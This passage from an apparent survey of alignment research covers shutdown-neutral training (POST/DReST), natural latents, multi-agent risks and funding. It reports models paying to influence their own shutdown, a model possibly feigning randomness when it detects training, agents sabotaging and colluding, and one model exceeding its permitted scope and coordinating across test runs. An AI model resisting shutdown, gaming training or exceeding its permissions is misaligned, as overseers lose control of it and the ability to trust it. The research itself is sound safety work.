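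Both of the shutdown theorems that Thornley discusses assume that an agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that any lack of preference disappears when one option gets slightly better. He proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in a particular way. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

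- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. People can have incomplete preferences in this sense. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over mint. Assigning each flavor a single number cannot represent those choices.

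Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply neutrality, which means the agent will not give anything up to make shutdown more likely at one time and less likely at another. Violating neutrality would be like deciding something with a coin toss and then paying somebody to weight the coin. Neutrality prevents the agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting requires giving something up, as hiding or copying itself to another server probably would.

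The agent's other goals can be bad. In one of Thornley's examples, it wants as many paperclips as possible in whatever lifespan it gets but still lets people shut it down. He therefore presents POST as a third line of defense, for cases where developers have failed to give an AI the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not.

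Thornley presents the theory as a guide to training. He calls this kind of research constructive decision theory and summarizes it as "we borrow from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering." *The Shutdown Problem*, his original proposal, treats as crucial the question of whether we can "train artificial agents to have these preferences."

### Training agents with DReST

The reward function for this is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent goes through the same environment many times and earns less for repeating a trajectory length it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

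λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in each of the first three rounds. In the fourth round, the multiplier is 0.85 for the short length and 1.17 for the long one.

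The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability, then does as well as possible at the chosen length.

They tested this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Neutrality here is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. Agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents trained on an ordinary reward. The ordinary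 agents nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time.

In practice, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. The team therefore removed the correction for m in another grid and varied one coin's value from a tenth of the other's to ten times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 across that range, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

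*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. In grids they had not trained on, DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality, while ordinary agents scored zero. The DReST agents were also 11% or 17% more useful, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers had not expected this gain, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

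The experiments on language models first tested whether training had made the models choose randomly between shutdown times, and then whether the models would lower the quality of their work to influence those times. In one prompt, the model's task is to summarize a legal case. It will probably shut down early, after producing a summary that scores 3, but it might shut down late, after producing one that scores 9. It can put effort into making late shutdown more likely, which lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the work is worse at either shutdown time.

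*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, as updated in October 2026, reports these results, with the figures for ordinary fine-tuning followed by those for DReST:

| Model | Neutrality score | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
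| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The neutrality scores are high, since with eight sampled answers per prompt even a model that chose perfectly at random would average only about 0.90. The models also kept choosing the better piece of work at each shutdown time. Added randomness does not fully explain the drop in payments, because it could only push payment rates toward 50%, and two models fell below that when the gain was small.

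However, an agent that fully met POST and the further conditions would never pay, and these models still paid in 66–93% of answers on the main test. They may satisfy POST only on prompts like those in training, or they may violate one of the other conditions, but the payment rates don't show which. The theory predicts the direction of the change and suggests what to investigate next, but it does not yet predict well how often a trained model will pay.

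Cullen and colleagues' earlier results looked better. They had reported that DReST roughly halved the average probability of influencing shutdown, for example from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results. They reran the experiments with larger models, randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. This kind of flaw is ordinary in behavioral tests, and the mathematics behind POST did not prevent it.

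Because Thornley defines preference by behavior, these tests measure the property directly, whereas a deception probe provides only indirect evidence of a lie. But the tests measure it only in the situations they cover. The prompts tell a model that it can choose when to shut down, so a model that recognized the test could answer at random during the test and behave differently in real use.

The neutrality results also don't show how much useful work developers would give up. The usefulness score compares an agent only with others that shut down at the same time, so an agent that shuts down early can get the maximum score while doing little. Thornley argues that neutral agents could still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. Thorstad thinks the technical solutions developed for the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax.

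POST does not directly limit the creation of other agents either. A reply under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a POST-agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that an agent building a different kind of successor would face its own alignment problem.

### Natural latents

Thornley's theory describes a way to choose between outcomes. John Wentworth and David Lorell instead study concepts, in particular when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. Several other agendas depend on such translation, so a result here could be useful well beyond agent foundations.

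*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which it infers rather than observes. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither part provides further information about the other:

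P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either part is enough to determine Λ, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Temperature is a good example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, two separate regions give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know it, the detailed motion of molecules in one region tells us almost nothing more about the other.

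Suppose Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of his, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each part on its own determines it, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, so it determines Alice's.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree unless the coin is close to fair. The average uncertainty about one batch's majority side, given the other batch, is 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

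This is a step toward explaining how different minds can share concepts, but it does not show where to find a concept in a network. Wentworth and Lorell's proof relies on Bob being allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent. Temperature is a function of the full state of one region of gas, but a mind that stored only the positions and speeds of molecules would have no separate representation of temperature. Somebody would still have to find the function that computes it. The theorem also applies only if the two minds agree about the relevant observations, and many sets of observations have no natural latent.

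It is unclear whether the concepts that matter most for alignment satisfy the natural latent conditions. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's update on their research, argues that "love" and "humor" may depend on how human minds are built, so they might not be natural concepts for an AI. Wentworth and Lorell answer a narrower question and call the conditions "a first step."

### Retargeting the search

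Wentworth has proposed a direct way to use a theory of concepts. In his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that an AI has learned roughly the concepts people use, and that it contains a general search process that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. People would then align it in three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends.
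2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search to pursue that concept.

If this worked, developers would not need to reward good behavior and hope that the right goal formed, which could avoid many of the problems with feedback training. But it requires far better interpretability tools than anyone has. Natural latents might help researchers find the concept, but they don't locate the search process or show how to rewire it. Researchers would also have to confirm that they had found the right representation, and most of their current methods for that rely on behavior.

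The dependence on interpretability is deliberate. *The Plan* (2025) describes the goal as understanding agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to generalize robustly, then finding a good target among the AI's concepts and retargeting the search. *The Plan* (2023) argues that abstraction is a bottleneck on many paths to alignment, including interpretability. Wentworth also writes that if natural abstraction is false, this "can easily sink interpretability altogether." By his account, then, both agendas rely on natural abstraction and could fail if it is false.

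Commenters on the retargeting post mostly doubt the assumption about search. One argues that a network might generate ten plans and pick the best. The result would then depend mostly on how the network generates the ten, so changing the goal it uses to pick one would do little. Another gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If somebody changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for recognizing winning positions would be of little use. A retargeted system might therefore work but be much less capable than systems trained for their original goals.

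Wentworth replies that people regularly take on unfamiliar goals. One example is a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth expects a sufficiently general AI to have a similar ability, and thinks a system without it might not be very dangerous. This is plausible for an AI that can do a wide range of jobs, but the ability may not sit in one part of the network that researchers could isolate and rewire.

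Weak interpretability tools would also be of little help with retargeting, because researchers have to identify the search before they can retarget it. In debate, one commenter points out, even imperfect interpretability could help a debater by revealing what an opponent was thinking about. Wentworth himself says that the basic version of retargeting is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

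Wentworth and Lorell have since moved their main effort beyond natural latents. *The Plan* (2025) says natural latents show what information needs to pass between parts of a system but reveal much less about how to represent it. To find the next result, Wentworth and Lorell are studying physical systems to see which summaries suit them, and trained networks to see which representations recur. The work on networks is a form of interpretability and is less developed than the work on physical systems.

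### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy starts from the learning process. She aims to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AIs we want, and to define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. According to Arb Research, this work should eventually yield "formal desiderata for a training setup", or precise requirements that developers could design a training process to meet.

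A central tool of learning theory is regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got with the best policy:

Regret = reward of the best policy − reward of the agent

A regret bound limits this gap for every environment in some class, so it can provide assurance about untested environments in that class.

Irreversible mistakes show why such a bound would constrain the training setup. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, one of which permanently ends all reward. The left button does this in one possible world, and the right button does it in another. The other button gives a reward of 1 at each of T steps. If the agent starts with no information and presses left with probability p, it expects to lose pT in the first world and (1 − p)T in the second, so it loses at least T/2 in one of them. No learning algorithm can avoid this, so the training setup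 has to supply information about the danger before the agent acts.

In earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy proved that an agent can get a good regret bound in environments with such traps if it can sometimes let a suitable advisor decide. A training setup based on this result would need an advisor who avoids the traps and a rule for when the agent should ask. But the proof covered only problems with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and developers would still need to find an advisor who recognizes the dangers of very advanced AI.

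Another strand, infra-Bayesianism, deals with a world too complicated for the agent to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over exact descriptions of the world, all of which may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set S of probability distributions instead, and choose the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in S of E_P[U | π]

where U is what the agent values. This is similar to the sets of possibilities that some supporters of formal verification want in a world model, and vague sets again make for a cautious agent that may achieve little.

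Most of the steps needed to apply these results to a large neural network are missing. Researchers need an account of what the AI should value, a translation between the theory's terms and ours, and an efficient algorithm that meets the requirements. If they find such an algorithm, it could replace current training. Otherwise they have to show that ordinary training comes close enough to the theory. Testing one trained network isn't enough to show this, because a regret bound covers a whole class of environments. Arb Research estimates that three full-time researchers work on the agenda.

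This leaves the agenda fairly independent of mainstream methods, largely because it has not reached the stage of training a system. That independence could last, since the algorithm might turn out to be quite different from today's, but developers cannot yet use the agenda as a fallback.

### Whether a better-chosen property is enough

The dependence on training may be harmless. Any engineering theory needs someone to implement it, and a theorist can make that easier by choosing a property that developers can reward accurately, such as POST. Developers can record when an agent shut down without asking a human rater whether its work was honest, so the difficulty of evaluating advanced work does not affect this part of the reward. Cullen and colleagues also used the theory to choose their next test, and the models' results on that test moved in the predicted direction.

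The dependence is much more serious if training cannot reliably instill any property that developers choose. Thornley lists four ways training an AI to have good goals could fail: developers may reward the wrong thing, the AI may learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, it may be impossible to check what the AI learned, and the AI may start resisting its training. He argues that the complexity of human preferences contributes to all four, so a simpler target should help with each. A simpler target clearly helps with choosing the reward, but it seems to help much less with a model that already acts to preserve another goal. Such a model could learn to choose shutdown times at random whenever it detects signs of training.

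Suppose mainstream alignment has failed, and the target and the training process are equally likely to be the cause. If POST would work with probability 0.7 when the target was at fault, and never when training was at fault, its chance of working is 0.35. POST would still be well worth having, but that chance is half of what someone would expect if they ignored that both approaches depend on training.

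Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that robustly instilling POST may be as hard as robust alignment with human preferences, and that POST would then be a poor failsafe. They plan to compare how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations. If POST carried over much better than a preference for honesty or helpfulness trained with equal effort, that would be good evidence that a simpler property helps. The existing experiments can't settle this because they compare DReST only with ordinary rewards.

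Time is another shared constraint. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year. The change is weak evidence about whether the team's results were correct or would have been useful with more time. Wentworth and Lorell expect to hand some of their work to AI if advanced systems arrive soon, but they think human understanding would remain the bottleneck, since somebody has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. Rapid AI progress could therefore cause mainstream methods to fail and also leave the theorists too little time to finish an alternative.

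## The shared focus on one misaligned model

Most alignment researchers study a single model whose goals may be wrong. If interpretability, formal verification, non-agentic AI and agent foundations all succeeded as their researchers hope, developers could build a powerful model and know that it is not scheming. That would do little to prevent the serious harm that could come from the way many such models interact, or from changes in companies, markets and governments as they hand work over to AI.

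Research agendas that all focus on one misaligned model protect against the same thing even when they succeed, whereas a shared premise makes agendas fail together. A funder who supports five methods of making one model safe has diversified the methods but still covers only one kind of risk.

### Where the researchers are

Arb Research's staffing estimates give a rough measure of the concentration.

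| Area | Entries | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (mainstream methods) | 1 group | More than 500 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384–934 |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9, one without an estimate | 14–73 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 1 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 1–10 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 40–65 |
| Multi-agent work mainly about how AIs interact | 2 of the 6 | 20–25 |

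Of the six multi-agent entries, one covers theory about how AIs interact and another covers tools for testing and auditing those interactions. Three are about whose values or which social norms an AI should follow. The last treats institutions, markets and cultures as things that can themselves be aligned or misaligned.

By the table's figures, mainstream methods have at least seven times as many researchers as all six entries together, and at least 20 times as many as the two on interaction. These figures are rough, and where the table adds up several entries, it probably counts some people more than once. For example, Lewis Hammond and Caspar Oesterheld appear in both entries on interaction. The reviewers also qualify the figure of 500 with "in some sense". It covers the teams at AI companies that train models further after they have learned to predict text, and much of their work is presumably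 product development.

More people worked on multi-agent research than on Scientist AI in late 2025, and perhaps more than on Guaranteed-Safe AI, so it is not unusually small for an alternative to the mainstream. The review leaves out policy, strategy and societal resilience, where much of the work on institutions would be, so the table is better evidence about research on interacting AIs than about research on institutions.

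### What alignment benchmarks measure

Benchmarks show a similar concentration, though the evidence is less direct. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited ten influential alignment benchmarks and one benchmark for AI judges, then added five more to check whether their choice of benchmarks had driven the result. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark on eight features of the interaction between a user and a model, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

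None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether a model helps its user check an answer. Only τ-bench got even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks focus on interaction, but each covers different parts of it. A benchmark that starts from real conversations doesn't necessarily measure interaction. Chatbot Arena, in which people compare models, got 4 of 16 possible points, while Arena-Hard, built from a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's prompts, got 1.

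Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can't establish how a deployed system will behave. They write its behavior as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting in which people use it. A medical assistant that answers at once and one that must first ask about allergies can run on the same model, so testing M alone cannot distinguish them. In 180 transcripts from three models, instructions to help users verify answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every set of instructions.

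The argument also applies to groups of AIs, because other AIs are part of the setting. But none of the audit's eight features would identify a test of how AIs treat one another, so the audit doesn't show how rare such tests are. It also included no tests for scheming. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states that most safety evaluations analyze models in isolation, but gives no count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents.

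### A group that fails although every member passes

In a made-up example, a thousand electric cars charge from one substation, which has 3 megawatts to spare at night. Each car needs one hour at 7 kilowatts, and an AI agent in each car picks one of the four cheapest hours. Testers run each agent on its own for many nights. Every agent passes because it always has the car ready by morning, never exceeds 7 kilowatts, and uses each of the four hours about a quarter of the time.

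If the agents choose independently, about 250 cars charge in each hour and draw 1.75 megawatts. An overload would require 429 cars to charge in the same hour, which is 13 standard deviations above the average and will practically never happen. But if the agents are copies of one model that makes the same choice whenever it sees the same date and prices, all 1,000 cars charge together, draw 7 megawatts and overload the substation every night. Each agent's record looks the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

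None of these agents has a wrong goal or hides anything from its owner. Making each agent choose at random would solve the problem, and developers could then test whether a single agent does this. But somebody has to think about the group first to see that random choice matters.

The correlation in this example is realistic. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports an Anthropic study which found that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so one poor decision tends to recur across many of them.

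Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) produced a similar failure in an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention works when everyone follows it, so testing either model under its own country's rules would probably have found nothing wrong.

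### Conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues call the driving agents' failure miscoordination because both agents had the same goal. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating. But they think more capable agents could worsen conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete.

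Conflict is the clearest case of harm that alignment would not prevent. If two people want incompatible things and each has a perfectly aligned agent, the agents will have the same dispute and may pursue it faster and on a larger scale. In Anthropic's study, agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the study, describes an experiment in which three Claude agents with incompatible instructions worked on one software project. Pricing agents in the study colluded. In another task, groups had to use facts that only one member knew, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. The wide range in accuracy suggests that better individual models can remove some group failures.

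Agents may also form a group when nobody intended them to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that in the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its permitted scope, instances of the model coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Testers usually treat runs as independent trials. If runs can influence one another, 43 of them provide less information than 43 independent trials would.

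Dung and Mai's table shows that collusion also threatens some alignment methods, such as debate. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of safety proposals are implicitly multi-agent, so research on groups of agents would help some of the single-model agendas too.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, might first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this patchwork AGI. In their small-scale example, one agent assigns the work on a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because a cheap specialized model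 is good enough for most tasks.

Developers who test models one at a time could miss when a group of models becomes dangerous. The change could be sudden if somebody introduces a better program for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone.

This scenario has become somewhat less likely since they wrote. They cited evidence that most models could manage software tasks only up to about three hours long. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The more a single model can do, the less reason to expect general intelligence to appear first in a group. But capable models also work in groups, so the problems of interaction remain.

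Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets where agents deal with one another, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in an environment separated from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check their outputs before these had effects outside it. They write that the layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. This would be hard to achieve if, for example, the monitors and the agents ran on the same model.

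### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes an existential catastrophe in which existing trends and incentives slowly erode people's influence over the economy, the state and other systems that society depends on. It requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden leap in capability. For example, a government has reason to listen to its citizens partly because it needs their work and taxes. If it got most of its revenue from AI-run companies instead, that reason would weaken, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

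The benefit of aligning a single model depends on what an aligned AI is supposed to do. An AI that follows instructions would help each company replace its staff, and each replacement might make sense for that company. An AI that cared about people's long-term influence might warn them or refuse to take part. Building the second kind is a more ambitious goal than building an AI that does what developers and users intend, and it would give AI developers a lot of say over what counts as people's interests.

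The argument is also hard to test, since it concerns whole societies over many years. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because institutions that are breaking down might no longer supply the investment, electricity and political stability that AI development needs. But a breakdown that halted AI progress could still leave people badly off.

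### Extending the four agendas to groups

Of the agendas, formal verification is the easiest to extend to multiple agents, at least where they interact through a system that people control. In the charging example, the substation could cap charging at 428 slots per hour, which would provide 1,712 slots over the four hours, enough for every car. If no car can draw power without a slot, engineers could prove that the load stays below 3 megawatts regardless of the agents' goals. Proving that a market will not harm people would be far harder, because the world model would have to include how people and other companies' AIs respond.

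LawZero's proposed guardrail has a weakness with groups of agents because it measures only the risk that one agent's action adds. If 999 other cars are about to charge at two o'clock, the substation will overload whether or not one more joins them. The guardrail therefore calculates almost no added risk and lets the last car charge, and by the same reasoning it allows each of the other 999. A better check would use the same Predictor to estimate how likely an overload is if every agent in the same position gets permission, but developers would need to know which agents those are. A trustworthy Predictor might also help governments and voters foresee the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

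Agent foundations already includes some of the necessary theory. Decision theorists study how agents should act when they can predict one another, and natural latents concern two minds that need to translate each other's concepts. But getting a trained network to meet a theorem's conditions is difficult, and it becomes harder with a group because the theorem may require every agent to meet them, including those from other companies. A group may also lack the good properties of its individual members. For example, a group of agents that each allow shutdown can be hard to stop if the remaining agents keep taking over the work of those shut down.

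Interpretability has the least to offer in cases like the charging example, where a probe has nothing to find because no agent has to represent the overload or intend harm. It is more promising against deliberate collusion, since agents that hide messages in ordinary text probably have some internal representation of what they are doing. But a company can usually read only its own models' activations. Some interpretability researchers are considering the wider problem. Arb Research also lists a paper by Been Kim and colleagues that presents "agentic interpretability" as a strategy against gradual disempowerment.

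### Whether single-model alignment should come first

Researchers who concentrate on single models can reply that their problem has to be solved first, because scheming agents would look for ways around any rules people made for the group. Hammond and colleagues concede that making a single advanced AI safe is a simpler problem but still far from solved, and Tomašev and colleagues include the safety of each agent among their layers.

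A small calculation shows what the reply establishes. Let a be the probability that single-model alignment fails disastrously, and b the probability of disaster from interactions or institutions if it succeeds. Then

P(disaster) = a + (1 − a)b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the total risk is 0.37. Halving a lowers it to 0.235, while halving b lowers it to 0.335. If a were 0.9, halving b would reduce the total by half a percentage point. Work on groups therefore matters less the more pessimistic someone is about single models. But even perfect single-model alignment leaves a risk of 0.1 in this example, and the formula doesn't account for how hard it is to halve either number. With more than 500 people working on mainstream methods and a few dozen on groups, the next researcher might well achieve more by working on groups.

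Some safeguards also work without single-model alignment. The limit on charging slots, for example, works whether or not the agents are aligned. Some safeguards may also be easier to introduce early, before millions of agents depend on systems that lack them. One argument for putting single-model alignment first is that societies already have competition law and financial regulation for some group failures. People may also notice a price cartel or an overloaded grid in time to correct it, but they might not get that chance with a capable model that was scheming.

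Attention to groups of AI systems grew in 2026. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the list of research priorities by Casper and Mindermann, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report that makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles. In September, the Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first chief executive. It also published *New Memo*, calling for evaluations of how agents behave when they interact with other systems.

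In the largest of these steps, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a funding call in June worth up to $10 million. It covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control large populations of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) explains that most current deployments are teams of agents run by a single organization, while the call is for research on agents that belong to different organizations. Grants are for up to $1 million over one or two years, with decisions planned for autumn 2026. The full $10 million would fund ten projects at the maximum, or 33 at $300,000 each. That would be a large increase for a field with 20 to 25 full-time researchers on interaction between AIs, though still small compared with the mainstream effort.

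## Shared funders and grant reviewers

A few funders pay for alignment research agendas that otherwise seem unrelated. If one of these funders changes its priorities, several agendas can stop at once, and reviewers who share a blind spot can reject the same kind of proposal everywhere. In the small field of multi-agent research, for example, the reviewers for Google DeepMind's funding call will have a lot of influence over what the field becomes. Sharing a funder does not, however, make two theories wrong together.

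### Company money and charitable money

AI companies pay for most of the work on mainstream methods but do not publish how much they spend. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of five large developers. If the roughly 500 people who work on mainstream methods each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the annual total would be $500 million. The cost per person is a guess, so the total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

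Charitable funding is easier to trace than company spending. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Company spending was therefore probably larger than Coefficient Giving's in 2025, but may not be in 2026.

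*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, compares the main charitable funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 226 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | not given |
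| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $30M | 89 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | not given |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 234 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 0 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 0 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | 0 |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own, probably because it counts a different set of grants. Some of the other money is only loosely connected to alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's program, for example, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

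One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add the squares, and divide one by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For the nine funders in the table, it is 1.8 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. Charitable funding is becoming less concentrated, but it is still far from evenly spread across the nine.

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. Having more donors makes the funding more secure, but it doesn't add independent judgment if the same staff choose the grants.

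### The funders behind each agenda

Of the 74 entries in Arb Research's review, 61 list at least one funder, and 26 of those list Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy, its former name. The next table counts the entries for each of six funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants. SFF distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, so the table counts it together with Tallinn, whom the Scientist AI entry lists by name.

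| Funder | All 74 entries | Interpretability (14 entries) | Guaranteed-Safe AI | Scientist AI | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 26 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 10 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| SFF or Tallinn | 9 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| LTFF or its parent, EA Funds | 6 | 2 | no | no | no |
| ARIA | 4 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | 3 | 0 | no | yes | no |

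Formal verification, non-agentic AI and Kosoy's learning theory have little in common as research, yet Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and ARIA support all three. Each agenda also has at least one other funder. Interpretability depends less on these three funders because AI companies appear in nine of its 14 entries, but those companies also fund mainstream alignment.

The counts don't show how much each funder gave, and they miss some funding. Thirteen entries name no funder, including seven of the nine theory entries. The natural abstractions entry is one of these, although Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $230,000 for David Lorell's. It also recommends $593,000 for the research program of Sam Eisenstat, whom Arb Research lists under agent foundations. Tallinn's funding is therefore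 probably more important to theory than the table suggests.

### How a grant gets approved

Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. One employee investigates, and a typical grant then needs active approval from one other person. The organization shortened this process in 2026 because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact.

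SFF relies mostly on outside recommenders to judge applications. Each recommender estimates how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct another dollar. Software combines these estimates to simulate how the money would be divided, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. In 2025, twelve recommenders in three tracks (main, fairness and freedom) distributed $34.33 million this way. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of it went to AI. The recommenders discuss applications and revise their numbers during the round, so they can correct one another's mistakes or adopt them.

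The LTFF gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. It is in a transitional period, so payments may be slow. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform into which the LTFF has also put about $2 million. Evaluators there rank projects, and funders rank projects, evaluators or both. When several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and nobody can veto a grant. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to add about $5 million.

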